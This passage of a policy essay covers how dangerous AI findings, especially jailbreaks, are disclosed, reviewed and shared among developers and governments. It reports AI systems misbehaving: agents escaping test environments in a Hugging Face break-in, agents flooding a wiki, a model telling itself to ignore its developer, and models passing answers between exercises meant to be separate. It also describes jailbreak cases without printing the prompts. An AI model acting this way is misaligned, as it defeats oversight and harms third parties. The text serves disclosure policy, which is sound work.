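This grows much more slowly than an exponential such as 2^*n*, which made the result sound alarming, but the O notation leaves out a constant in the exponent that makes an enormous difference in practice. At *n* = 256, the size both standards use, *n*^(log₂ *n*) is 2^64. If the exponent is 16 times as large, it is 2^1024. CIRG estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few for the new attack to break the weakest versions of the standards. The best attacks already known need vastly less computation and are still impractical. The more secure versions of the standards add components but keep *n* at 256, so they don't grow in the way that would make the new attack most useful.

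CIRG advised organizations to keep moving to the post-quantum standards, choose the highest security level they could support and make it easy to swap one scheme for another. It expected researchers to improve the attack soon. It also asked AI companies to share which systems they had failed to break and how hard they had tried. The review was limited because outsiders can check a proof of an attack, but they had only Anthropic's word that it had found no better attacks on other lattice systems.

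Two weeks was quick for work this difficult, but rumors spread faster. On November 26, *Nature* speculated about a devastating breakthrough. Then Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to CIRG's website, which listed a forthcoming statement without giving its subject. Weis later clarified that the group was independent of Anthropic and that he had not meant to hint at anything. Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that the site also didn't explain how the group chose its cases or whether it had any formal authority.

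Knodel (2026) praised the panel in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, but noted that announcing it had fed the panic, because people took the review as evidence of a catastrophe. A permanent committee that met every month would mostly avoid this problem, since nobody could infer anything from a meeting.

A second, more serious set of findings became public on December 2, two days after the panel reported. The National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that posed "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information." The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat." According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile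 the two notices. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the NSA's call for faster upgrades. Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity shares soared, as Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) describe in *The world is not ending*.

On December 5, the two companies explained themselves in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when." The weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards, were unrelated to the lattice papers, and were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods, the exact dates of discovery, and the names of the affected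 algorithms. Both companies also brought forward their own switch to the post-quantum standards, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

Withholding the methods was probably right. Replacing cryptography across the internet takes years, so a published attack could remain useful for a long time. Defenders also don't need the details, because the remedy is to adopt the post-quantum standards no matter which older algorithm is weak. The case for hiding the algorithms' names is less clear, because naming them would have helped defenders decide what to replace first as well as helping attackers decide where to look.

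The secrecy is unlikely to last. Two companies had already found weaknesses separately, and they warned in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs." Announcing that weaknesses exist also encourages others to look for them. The companies and the government therefore had to prompt defenders to act soon, even at the risk of attracting attackers.

They could have done so with much less confusion. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) called the disclosure "messy and confusing," and described how people filled the gap with fears that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Unlike with the lattice results, outsiders had no technical assessment to read. The government is also not a neutral judge of what to reveal, because the NSA spies on other countries' communications as well as protecting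 American ones. If a few members of a panel like CIRG had seen the findings in confidence, they could have published a paragraph on how serious the weaknesses were without revealing how they worked.

### A committee for several AI safety organizations

AI safety organizations do not appear to have a shared committee that rules on difficult findings. Conjecture's agreed arbiter for joint projects and the company review boards that Wasil and colleagues proposed would each fill part of that role. The US review body and CIRG are two models for combining such ideas across organizations.

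| | US review body for pathogen research | CIRG |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Officials and experts, in fields from microbiology to law enforcement | 21 cryptographers from universities, research institutions and industry |
| Authority | Recommends; the funding agency decides | None stated |
| Time | 90 days, or 30 if urgent | 14 days in its first case |
| What the public sees | Yearly report | Assessment released with the findings |

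CIRG is the better template for most AI findings because developers replace their models so often that a 90-day review could take up much of a result's useful life. But CIRG's members all understand lattices or related mathematics, and an AI committee might have to assess a biological test result one month and a flaw in a monitoring system the next. It would need a pool of specialists in biology, computer security and machine learning, from which a coordinator could choose three or four for each case. Some should come from outside AI, to reduce shared blind spots.

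Small panels would also protect rivals' secrets. Conjecture calculates that if each person is 99% reliable, a secret stays safe 97% of the time with three people but only 81% with 21. Anthropic likewise sent its lattice results to several cryptographers but, as far as is known, not to all 21. No competitor's employee should see details of how a company trains its models. The panel could often work from a general description.

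If two developers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, separately submitted the same weakness, only the committee would know that both had found it and that it was therefore unlikely to stay secret for long. The committee could advise both to speed up their plans without telling either about the other.

An oversight committee's authority could start small. Members might promise to consult the committee before publishing anything that could contribute to mass casualties, and to wait 14 days for an answer. If none came, they could decide for themselves whether to publish. The committee could extend the wait by majority vote if it gave written reasons and set a new date. Companies would also have to let their employees consult the committee, since asking it for advice might otherwise count as a leak.

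Fourteen days is still too long if attackers are already using a jailbreak. Under the US pathogen policy, the team reports a dangerous result within 24 hours, and the review comes later. AI researchers could likewise warn the affected developer at once and ask the committee only about publication.

Critics would worry that the companies such a committee advises could capture it. Those companies would probably pay for it, and many qualified people have worked for one of them or hope to. Biology has not solved this problem either. The new US review body is called "independent", but the agencies that fund the research are responsible for setting it up. An AI committee could take money from several sources, publish its members' interests and bar them from cases involving a recent employer. These measures would reduce the risk but not remove it, so the committee should rule only on whether a finding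 is dangerous. A company should not be able to cite the committee's approval for withholding a result that is harmless but embarrassing.

The committee would also have to decide which findings it covers. The US government has just replaced its lists of pathogens with a general definition of risk, because the lists missed any danger not on them. Scientists now complain that they can't tell what the definition covers. An AI committee could publish a short list of findings that members must always submit and invite them to ask about anything else. It could also release anonymized summaries of its decisions so that researchers can learn what it considers dangerous.

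A voluntary committee has no power over organizations that refuse to join. Even the US government has this problem, since its ban applies only to federally funded research. It pressures other institutions by warning that they may lose eligibility for future funding if they ignore the rules. Funders of AI safety research could similarly ask grantees to join a committee, but this would give the funders even more influence over the field.

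But a committee can help even if some groups don't join. If 20 groups decide independently, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly releasing a dangerous finding, there is a 64% chance that at least one will release it. If 16 of them instead follow a committee with the same 5% chance, only five independent decisions remain, and the overall chance of release falls to 23%.

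## Reporting jailbreaks to the companies affected

A company needs to know at once about a jailbreak that works on its model, even though a committee may spend two weeks deciding whether somebody should publish it. Software security uses a routine called coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it and publishes after an agreed time. AI developers follow this routine for flaws in their websites and apps, but much less consistently for jailbreaks.

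### How coordinated disclosure works for software

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a program that lets strangers read users' files. She privately reports the flaw to the program's maker, with steps to reproduce it. The maker triages the report, checking that the flaw is real and deciding how urgently to deal with it. Programmers then write a fix during an embargo, when the researcher keeps the flaw secret. Once the fix is out or the embargo ends, the maker or the researcher publishes an advisory that tells users what was wrong and which version to install.

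Without a deadline, a company could keep a finding private forever and would have little reason to hurry. Anthropic sets similar deadlines when Claude finds flaws in other people's software. Outside security firms help check the findings and notify the software's maintainers privately, according to Anthropic (2026). Anthropic aims to share the details with defenders within 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, unless it has a compelling security reason to do otherwise.

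Some flaws affect products from many companies, and the finder may not know which companies. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has handled such cases since 1988. It receives reports, contacts the affected companies, helps them agree on timing and publishes an advisory. It normally publishes after 45 days, whether or not the companies have a fix, so a company can't keep a flaw secret by ignoring the report.

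### How jailbreaks differ

A developer that learns of a jailbreak usually trains a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to block similar attempts. The classifier will miss some variations and block some harmless questions, so the developer has to decide how many ordinary users to inconvenience. The finder may not agree that the jailbreak is fixed. Setting a publication date avoids that argument, but the jailbreak may still partly work then, so the finder has to leave out more detail than an advisory about a software flaw would.

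Severity is also harder to agree on. Judging a biological jailbreak requires someone who can tell whether the model's answers are accurate and hard to find elsewhere. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a jailbreak one developer puts in its top category might barely interest another. Despite its contacts at the developers, FAR.AI finds that companies dispute its severity ratings and set their own timetables for fixes.

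Longpre and Appel write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers report a jailbreak to only one company or to nobody, even though it may work on several companies' models. Testing also carries legal risk for researchers, because a company could read its bans on "reverse engineering" or automated data collection as covering safety research.

Anthropic's researchers found a weakness, which they named many-shot jailbreaking, that affected its own models and several competitors'. Anthropic briefed other developers informally and in confidence before publishing a paper about it in April 2024, and said it wanted such sharing to become normal. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* likewise proposed a standing process for developers to tell each other about significant risks and ways to reduce them. Companies can brief their rivals because their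 staff know whom to call, but independent researchers often don't.

### Standard reports, safe harbor and a coordination center

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sets out a system for people without such contacts. Its 34 authors included specialists in security, law and machine learning, and some worked at Google and Microsoft.

Their first proposal is a standard flaw report. The finder would identify the system and the time of the test, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy it violates. For a harmful output, the finder should also report how often it appears, such as in 14 of 50 attempts, because a rate is more useful to the company than a single screenshot.

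The authors also want each developer to run a disclosure program with a broad scope and a safe harbor, which is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules. In Longpre and Appel's version, the company would promise not to take legal action unless it had evidence that a researcher had broken the rules. Researchers could report anonymously and still exchange messages with the company while it worked on a fix. Many companies offer only an email address, which doesn't support this well.

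"In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough" proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center for flaws that affect several companies. The center would pass each report to the developers, app makers, model-hosting sites and government agencies that need it, and eventually to the public. It would also set the embargo for sensitive flaws and handle companies' requests for more time.

### What each developer accepts

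The table shows how outsiders could report jailbreaks in 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's August article is the source for the entries on Google, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Meta, and for the terms of Anthropic's cyber program.

| Developer | Ways to report a jailbreak | Limits on disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (biological) | Private bounty of up to $35,000; public form; email | Bounty participants need consent to disclose a jailbreak, even after a fix |
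| Anthropic (cyber, Fable 5) | Program open to anyone, unpaid | Finders agree on timing with Anthropic, and may tell other affected developers |
| OpenAI (biological) | Private bounty of $50,000 | A confidentiality agreement covers prompts, outputs, findings and communications |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal form inside its products | None described |
| SpaceXAI | Email address | None described |
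| Meta | Excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure program | None described |

The two biological bounties are similar. OpenAI announced in July that its program would become permanent, and doubled the reward from $25,000 to $50,000 (*Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026). Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) if accepted. The broad confidentiality terms in the table come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened in April. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives participants free access to a test version of its model, so they have permission to attack it. Anthropic grades their submissions at its sole discretion, using an internal rubric.

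Researchers whom these programs reject, or who won't sign, have had other ways to report biological jailbreaks to Anthropic. Its help page *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, from January 2026, offered a form for universal biological jailbreaks. In May, the rules of its separate bug bounty for infrastructure and code also invited people to email in jailbreaks, though these earned no reward. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore overstate the problem at Anthropic when they argue that such researchers have nowhere safe to report a biological jailbreak.

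It is less clear that these routes are safe for the researcher. The bug bounty's rules include a safe harbor and a promise to acknowledge reports within three business days, but they put jailbreaks out of scope, so a researcher who reports one can't be sure that either applies. Anthropic alone decides who acted in good faith, and it promises only not to take legal action, so it could still close the researcher's account.

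Anthropic's policies on warning other companies also conflict. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) asks anyone who finds a flaw that affects several AI services to report it to each of them, and promises never to restrict such reports. The biological bounty's NDA has no exception for these reports. An unpaid volunteer who emails Anthropic may therefore be freer to warn OpenAI than a paid bounty participant.

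SpaceXAI asks people to report problems with its models to a safety email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included partly redacted evidence of instructions for a highly destructive chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply. The failure he reported was about as serious as a chatbot can have, though one unanswered email can't show how the company treats reports in general.

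Google's tools are poorly suited to reporting jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the thumbs-down button, which lets users label an answer as unsafe but doesn't confirm that anyone has received the complaint. Google's legal form is for unlawful content, and the company warns that it may not act on a submission. Neither tool has a place to explain how the jailbreak works.

### The developers' reasons

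Google says disclosure programs are the wrong solution for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts." Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Even if Google is right about how long a full fix takes, it could use a detailed report in the meantime to look for misuse and suspend the accounts responsible. Chipmakers accept reports of flaws they can't fully fix, such as Spectre.

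The case for confidentiality is better, at least for a while. An attacker could use a working jailbreak before the developer blocks it. The bounty programs also give participants a list of dangerous biology questions, and publishing these could point attackers toward useful lines of inquiry or let a developer train its model to refuse only those questions. Details of one bypass might help somebody find another. These are reasons to withhold prompts, outputs and test questions, but they don't explain why a participant can't reveal, a year after the company fixes a jailbreak, that it existed and how long the company took to fix it.

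Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them." Some people evidently won't sign one. When OpenAI advertised its April bounty, commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, complained that participants would have no recourse if the company rejected their submission. One said the work was in their area but the NDA was a lot to ask. It's unclear from a few forum comments how many skilled researchers stay away, but those who do are more likely to post a jailbreak publicly or keep it to themselves.

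Anthropic has argued that a lack of well-paid, legitimate ways to report jailbreaks is dangerous because someone malicious who finds one might sell it on the black market. This is a good argument for bounties, but it doesn't support permanent secrecy, which makes legitimate reporting less attractive.

### The Claude Fable 5 episode

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model with strong safeguards, to the public. It also released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners who defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model identified several software vulnerabilities for the researchers and wrote code showing how to exploit one.

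News of the jailbreak soon passed from the researchers to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and White House officials, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. On June 12, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either version, even if they were in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access. The US government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from CNAS, a Washington think tank.

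The two sides disagreed about almost everything else. CNAS reports that the government acted after Anthropic failed to fix the jailbreak immediately and disable access, and that officials said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Moussouris, who said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents.

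Anthropic then tested other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight it tried could write the same exploit. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic ran the tests itself, and the claim it was testing had lost it a great deal of business, but Moussouris's reading supports the results.

The jailbreak may have been trivial, but it led to an 18-day shutdown. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and CyberScoop expected it to make Fable 5 harder to use for defending computer systems.

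In an ordinary software disclosure, Amazon and Anthropic would have had weeks to agree on how serious the flaw was. In this case, the order came only three days after the model's release. A government can't always wait, since a dangerous jailbreak can do harm within hours, but it needs some way to tell which jailbreaks are that urgent.

Anthropic opened its cyber program to anyone and began setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. Both changes are improvements for people who find flaws.

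### Scoring a jailbreak's severity

Anthropic also began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Fortune (2026) reported that the plan included a shared playbook for how to respond. In the first draft, which Anthropic published after Fable 5's return, graders score a cyber jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
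- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily attackers can obtain the technique.

The total places the jailbreak in one of five bands, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each band meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is automatically rated CJS-0. Graders can raise the final rating, for example when a fix is unlikely soon, but they can't lower it, which limits a company's ability to argue for a lower rating.

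Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would score zero because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

If Anthropic's tests were right, the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers reported belongs at or near the bottom of this scale. Anthropic had an obvious interest in a scale that would produce that result. But a scale should measure what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, and Amazon is helping to draft this one.

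A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability, while one that is already public gets the maximum score. This makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but if companies tied rewards or repair deadlines to the total score, a researcher who posted a jailbreak online could get a faster response than one who reported it quietly.

Comparing a jailbroken model with existing tools is also a problem, because those tools include other companies' models. If one jailbreak works on three companies' models, each company could point to the other two and claim that its own model adds little. Graders should compare the jailbroken model with rival models that have not been jailbroken.

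CNAS proposed similar criteria but wanted the government to do the assessment. Under its plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department, and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and authorize public disclosure. The affected company, which has a product to protect, would no longer assess the finding. But officials could keep a finding private, so finders would still need a disclosure deadline.

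In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system of its own. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, the system software companies use to rank vulnerabilities. The Forum's scale might reach more developers than one led by Anthropic, but the companies would still be setting the standard for rating their own failures.

### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

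Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes now. NDAs should cover prompts and harmful outputs, but they should let finders warn governments and other affected developers, and describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Each company should publish its grading rubric in enough detail for an outside expert to apply it, and ideally let finders appeal to such an expert. Reporting channels should stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm. Developers should also regularly share jailbreak data and defenses with one another, and the Frontier Model Forum already has an agreement for this.

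A company could make the first three changes by itself, and Anthropic's cyber program already includes most of the first. The appeals process is the most valuable addition because it would make a habit of underrating jailbreaks visible. A company's leadership would have to approve any decision to overrule the independent expert and count it in published statistics.

For the longer term, the two authors propose an independent clearinghouse, much like Longpre and colleagues' coordination center. It would accept reports, grade them against one rubric and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help the finder publish, pay a reward from a fund the developers support, and report how quickly each company fixes its models.

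Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the clearinghouse to check submitters' identities, while Longpre and Appel want to allow anonymous reports. Identity checks make sense before the clearinghouse pays people or shows them others' findings. Requiring them just to submit a report would do little good, because the sender already has the jailbreak, and would scare off people who fear a company will ban them.

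In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's process. CERT/CC has decades of experience handling embargoes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave caution that FLARE-AI is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to respond. CERT/CC's expertise is in software, so it would also need help judging whether a model's answer about a pathogen is dangerous.

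### One jailbreak, three companies

Lena, an imaginary independent researcher, finds on March 1 that a jailbreak gets Northgate's model to answer dangerous biology questions. It also works on models from Halden and Quill. Northgate and Halden run private bounty programs with terms like Anthropic's and OpenAI's, while Quill has only an email address for reports. Lena has probably broken all three companies' usage policies by testing their models.

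Under current terms, Lena applies to Northgate's program, waits two weeks, signs an NDA and submits her report. Northgate rates the jailbreak as moderate, using a rubric she can't see, and blocks it on April 10. Lena wants to warn Halden and Quill, but the NDA doesn't clearly allow it, and Northgate doesn't consent until May. Halden admits her to its program and blocks the jailbreak in June. Quill sends only an automatic reply. In July, the jailbreak still works on Quill's model, and Lena can't publicly reveal that it worked on Northgate's and Halden's.

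She would have done better to email all three companies on March 1, before signing anything. She might have lost the bounties, and the email would have given her no legal protection, but Northgate would have received the warning about two weeks earlier, and Halden and Quill at least two months earlier.

With a clearinghouse, Lena files one standard report on March 1. By March 4, specialists have confirmed that the jailbreak works on all three models and rated it high severity. The clearinghouse notifies the companies and a government agency that day, and sets a 45-day embargo like CERT/CC's. Northgate has a working classifier on March 14 and shares its training examples, which help Halden finish four days later. Quill asks for two more weeks and blocks the jailbreak on April 28. On May 2, Lena publishes a general account under her own name, without the prompts or the model's answers. The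 clearinghouse pays her and records repair times of 10, 14 and 55 days.

This version assumes that Quill cooperates. When a software vendor doesn't, CERT/CC normally publishes the vulnerability anyway, but nobody should publish a working biological jailbreak to punish a slow company. The clearinghouse could instead announce that Quill had left a high-severity jailbreak unfixed past the deadline, without describing the jailbreak. The announcement might attract attackers to Quill's model, so the clearinghouse would have to weigh that danger against the pressure it would put on Quill.

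Giving the government early notice carries a risk for the companies too. After Fable 5, they may fear that an unchecked report will get their models taken off the market. The clearinghouse could reduce that fear by always sending its severity rating with the notice.

A clearinghouse would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks that attackers would want to steal, and its embargoes could fail. Chipmakers kept Spectre and a related flaw private for about seven months, but the news came out in January 2018, six days before the planned date, after outsiders noticed unusual changes to Linux. The clearinghouse should therefore delete working prompts once the companies no longer need them, and have a short public warning ready in case an embargo fails.

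If Quill had released its model's weights for download, it could not fix the copies people already had, however long the embargo lasted. The clearinghouse could still give Quill time to strengthen its next model, and could warn companies that run the current one to add their own filters. Lena would have to leave her method out of anything she published for as long as people kept using the downloaded copies.

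## Sharing among developers and with governments

Six large developers already exchange some findings through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. An independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks has only been proposed. Companies also report findings to governments, some voluntarily and some because the law requires it. The outside researchers who discover many of the problems receive very little of this information.

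### How competitors share through the Forum

An intermediary can give AI companies one set of rules for sharing sensitive findings, replacing separate contracts between every pair of companies. Six companies would need 15 such contracts, and ten would need 45. Each contract would have to settle who may see a rival's jailbreak, what they may do with it and whether the exchange is legal. In March 2025, every member of the Frontier Model Forum (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a single information-sharing agreement, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

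An intermediary can also make sure a warning reaches the right people. Before the agreement, the Forum practiced by alerting researchers at other member companies to Anthropic's jailbreak publications and OpenAI's threat reports. Those briefings drew on work the companies were publishing themselves, whereas the agreement lets members share material that stays private.

The agreement covers three kinds of information:

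- **Vulnerabilities** include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in a model's training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. Members can share who might be responsible, how they operate and what traces they leave.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

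The Forum deliberately limited the scope to risks to national security and public safety, so a jailbreak that only makes a customer-service chatbot swear would presumably not qualify.

Only members of the Frontier Model Forum receive information shared through the group, and they may use it only for safety and security. In May 2026, the Forum published nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. For example, a member that received a rival's jailbreak could train a classifier to block it, but could not use it in an advertisement about the rival's weak safeguards.

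These limits also help members comply with competition law, which restricts exchanges that could help rivals avoid competing, such as discussions of prices or future products. A jailbreak prompt reveals little about either, but a dangerous-capability result for an unreleased model might reveal what its developer is about to sell. The Forum says its legal and technical systems protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It has not explained how they do so, who checks that members keep to the permitted uses, or what happens to members that don't.

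Some misuse of shared findings would be almost impossible to detect. Once a company's researchers learn that a rival's model has a capability, they know it is possible and can't forget this when they return to their own work. Members therefore have a good reason to share jailbreaks more freely than capability results.

### What the members have shared

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It said they had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, questions that both legitimate researchers and attackers might ask. In May, the Forum said the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

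Neither update says how many jailbreaks the members shared, how many companies contributed, or how quickly anyone fixed a model as a result. An outsider can't tell whether members use the channel every day or have used it only a few times. The Forum could publish yearly totals without helping an attacker or identifying a company. If it is reluctant, the most likely reasons are that the numbers are small or that nobody has kept count.

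The Forum also said in February that it intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. That does not appear to have happened. The May brief still described the Forum as working toward expansion. The Forum's *Publications* list, whose latest entry is dated July 31, includes no announcement of a new participant, and no outside company appears to have announced joining since.

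SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers are therefore outside the arrangement, although a jailbreak found at Anthropic may also work on their models. Admitting SpaceXAI looks fairly simple, since it could sign the existing agreement. Admitting Chinese companies is harder, because details of an unfixed flaw in American models could help the Chinese government attack those models. The Forum could warn a Chinese developer about a flaw in that developer's model without giving it access to the other findings members share.

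In August 2026, a broader alliance of more than 120 technology organizations, including the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced plans for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a draft in which members would confidentially report security incidents and near misses and analyze them together. SAFE could then publish tests and guidance for anyone to use, which would help many people who aren't members. It would be governed independently so that no single company controlled the findings.

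### Sharing, reporting and response

In May 2026, the Forum complained that people confuse information sharing with incident reporting and incident response. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, stopping OpenAI's agents and repairing the damage was incident response, which has to happen immediately. Notifying a regulator was incident reporting, which is one-way and usually required by law. Explaining to Anthropic or Google how the agents escaped, so that those companies could check their own test environments, would be information sharing, which is normally voluntary and two-way and can happen without an incident.

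A regulator that demands a full explanation within days will get either a guess or a late report, so the Forum wants deadlines that leave time for analysis. Asking for a brief notice at once and an explanation later would meet most of this concern. The Forum also warns that collecting reports achieves little if nobody at the agency can act on them.

The harder disagreement is over near misses, such as an agent that tries to leave its test environment and fails. The Forum thinks companies should generally share these voluntarily, because a broad duty to report would send regulators too many trivial cases. GovAI, an AI policy research institute, disagrees. Its September 2026 paper, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, recommends that governments require companies to report near misses. It notes that the public learned of recent incidents from outside researchers, government evaluators,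 the companies that agents had hacked, and AI firms' own announcements, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules.

GovAI has the better case on serious near misses. A company has little incentive to voluntarily report an alarming failure that nobody else noticed, and such failures may be the best warning of a disaster. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted by Muncaster, thinks near misses would be the most valuable part of an exchange like SAFE because an agent that probes a boundary and fails "never gets published." But a duty to report could discourage companies from looking for problems. American aviation partly addresses this problem by letting pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details. The aviation regulator then generally waives penalties for unintentional violations. GovAI suggests testing similar legal protection for AI companies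 that report early and candidly.

### What the law adds

California's 2025 frontier AI law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the office must publish an anonymized summary each year starting in 2027. The law therefore gives the state information it might not otherwise get, but gives other developers very little they could use to fix their models.

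The law also misses some serious events because its definition of an incident mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk. According to GovAI, California officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learned with the rest of the industry. Two of GovAI's other recommendations would require outside investigations of sufficiently serious cases and make sure the lessons reach other companies.

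*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's law, also concludes that the state needs to ensure that it learns enough about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so California's choices about what counts as an incident may spread. Britain has no equivalent duty, and in November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in British regulation.

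No national system would automatically warn developers in another country. In October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents so that lessons would spread beyond one country or company, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

### OpenAI's deadlines

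OpenAI said it would set rules for disclosing misalignment after outside researchers exposed an incident involving its agents. On September 4, 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by the agents on a German wiki for software developers that people had edited only about 20 times in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how the researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged the day after the report that it had not publicly disclosed the incident. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes the company as saying it was "past time" to define when and how to share such incidents.

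On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with reports on six other cases. Under the framework, any employee can flag a case for review by the safety and alignment teams, who assign it to one of three tracks. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI will disclose a case within six business days if it is ready, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Cases that need a larger investigation take longer, and Fried and Sabin give no deadline for them. Employees who want a case disclosed but are overruled can take it to senior leadership.

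These deadlines are short, but they may not apply to the most important cases. OpenAI expects to use the slowest track mainly for complex cases involving third parties, and both the Hugging Face break-in and the wiki episode affected someone else's website. OpenAI can publish an initial notice while it investigates, but it can also delay the details for security or legal reasons, or to honor a disclosure agreement with another organization. Some delay is sensible when the other organization still has a vulnerability to fix. A fixed date for the initial notice would make it harder to use an investigation as an excuse for not disclosing anything.

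The deadlines also don't help if nobody notices an incident. OpenAI said the six reports covered behavior it had observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October, about 11 months before publication. The company may have found it late.

The six reports are nonetheless useful to other developers. In one, an unreleased model wrote instructions to itself to ignore messages from its developer, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. In another, models used an internal software store as a message board to pass answers between training exercises that were supposed to be separate. Competitors can search their own records for the same behavior, and attackers learn almost nothing from the reports, so findings like these don't need to go through a private channel.

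OpenAI can change or ignore its framework at any time, and says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators. It might do so through a new standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch by early 2027, without government oversight, as The Information reported in September in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the body would set standards for reporting incidents, testing models and certifying auditors, but its enforcement powers were still undefined. A common reporting deadline would at least stop a company from looking more dangerous than the others just because it reports more.

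### What government institutes receive and pass on

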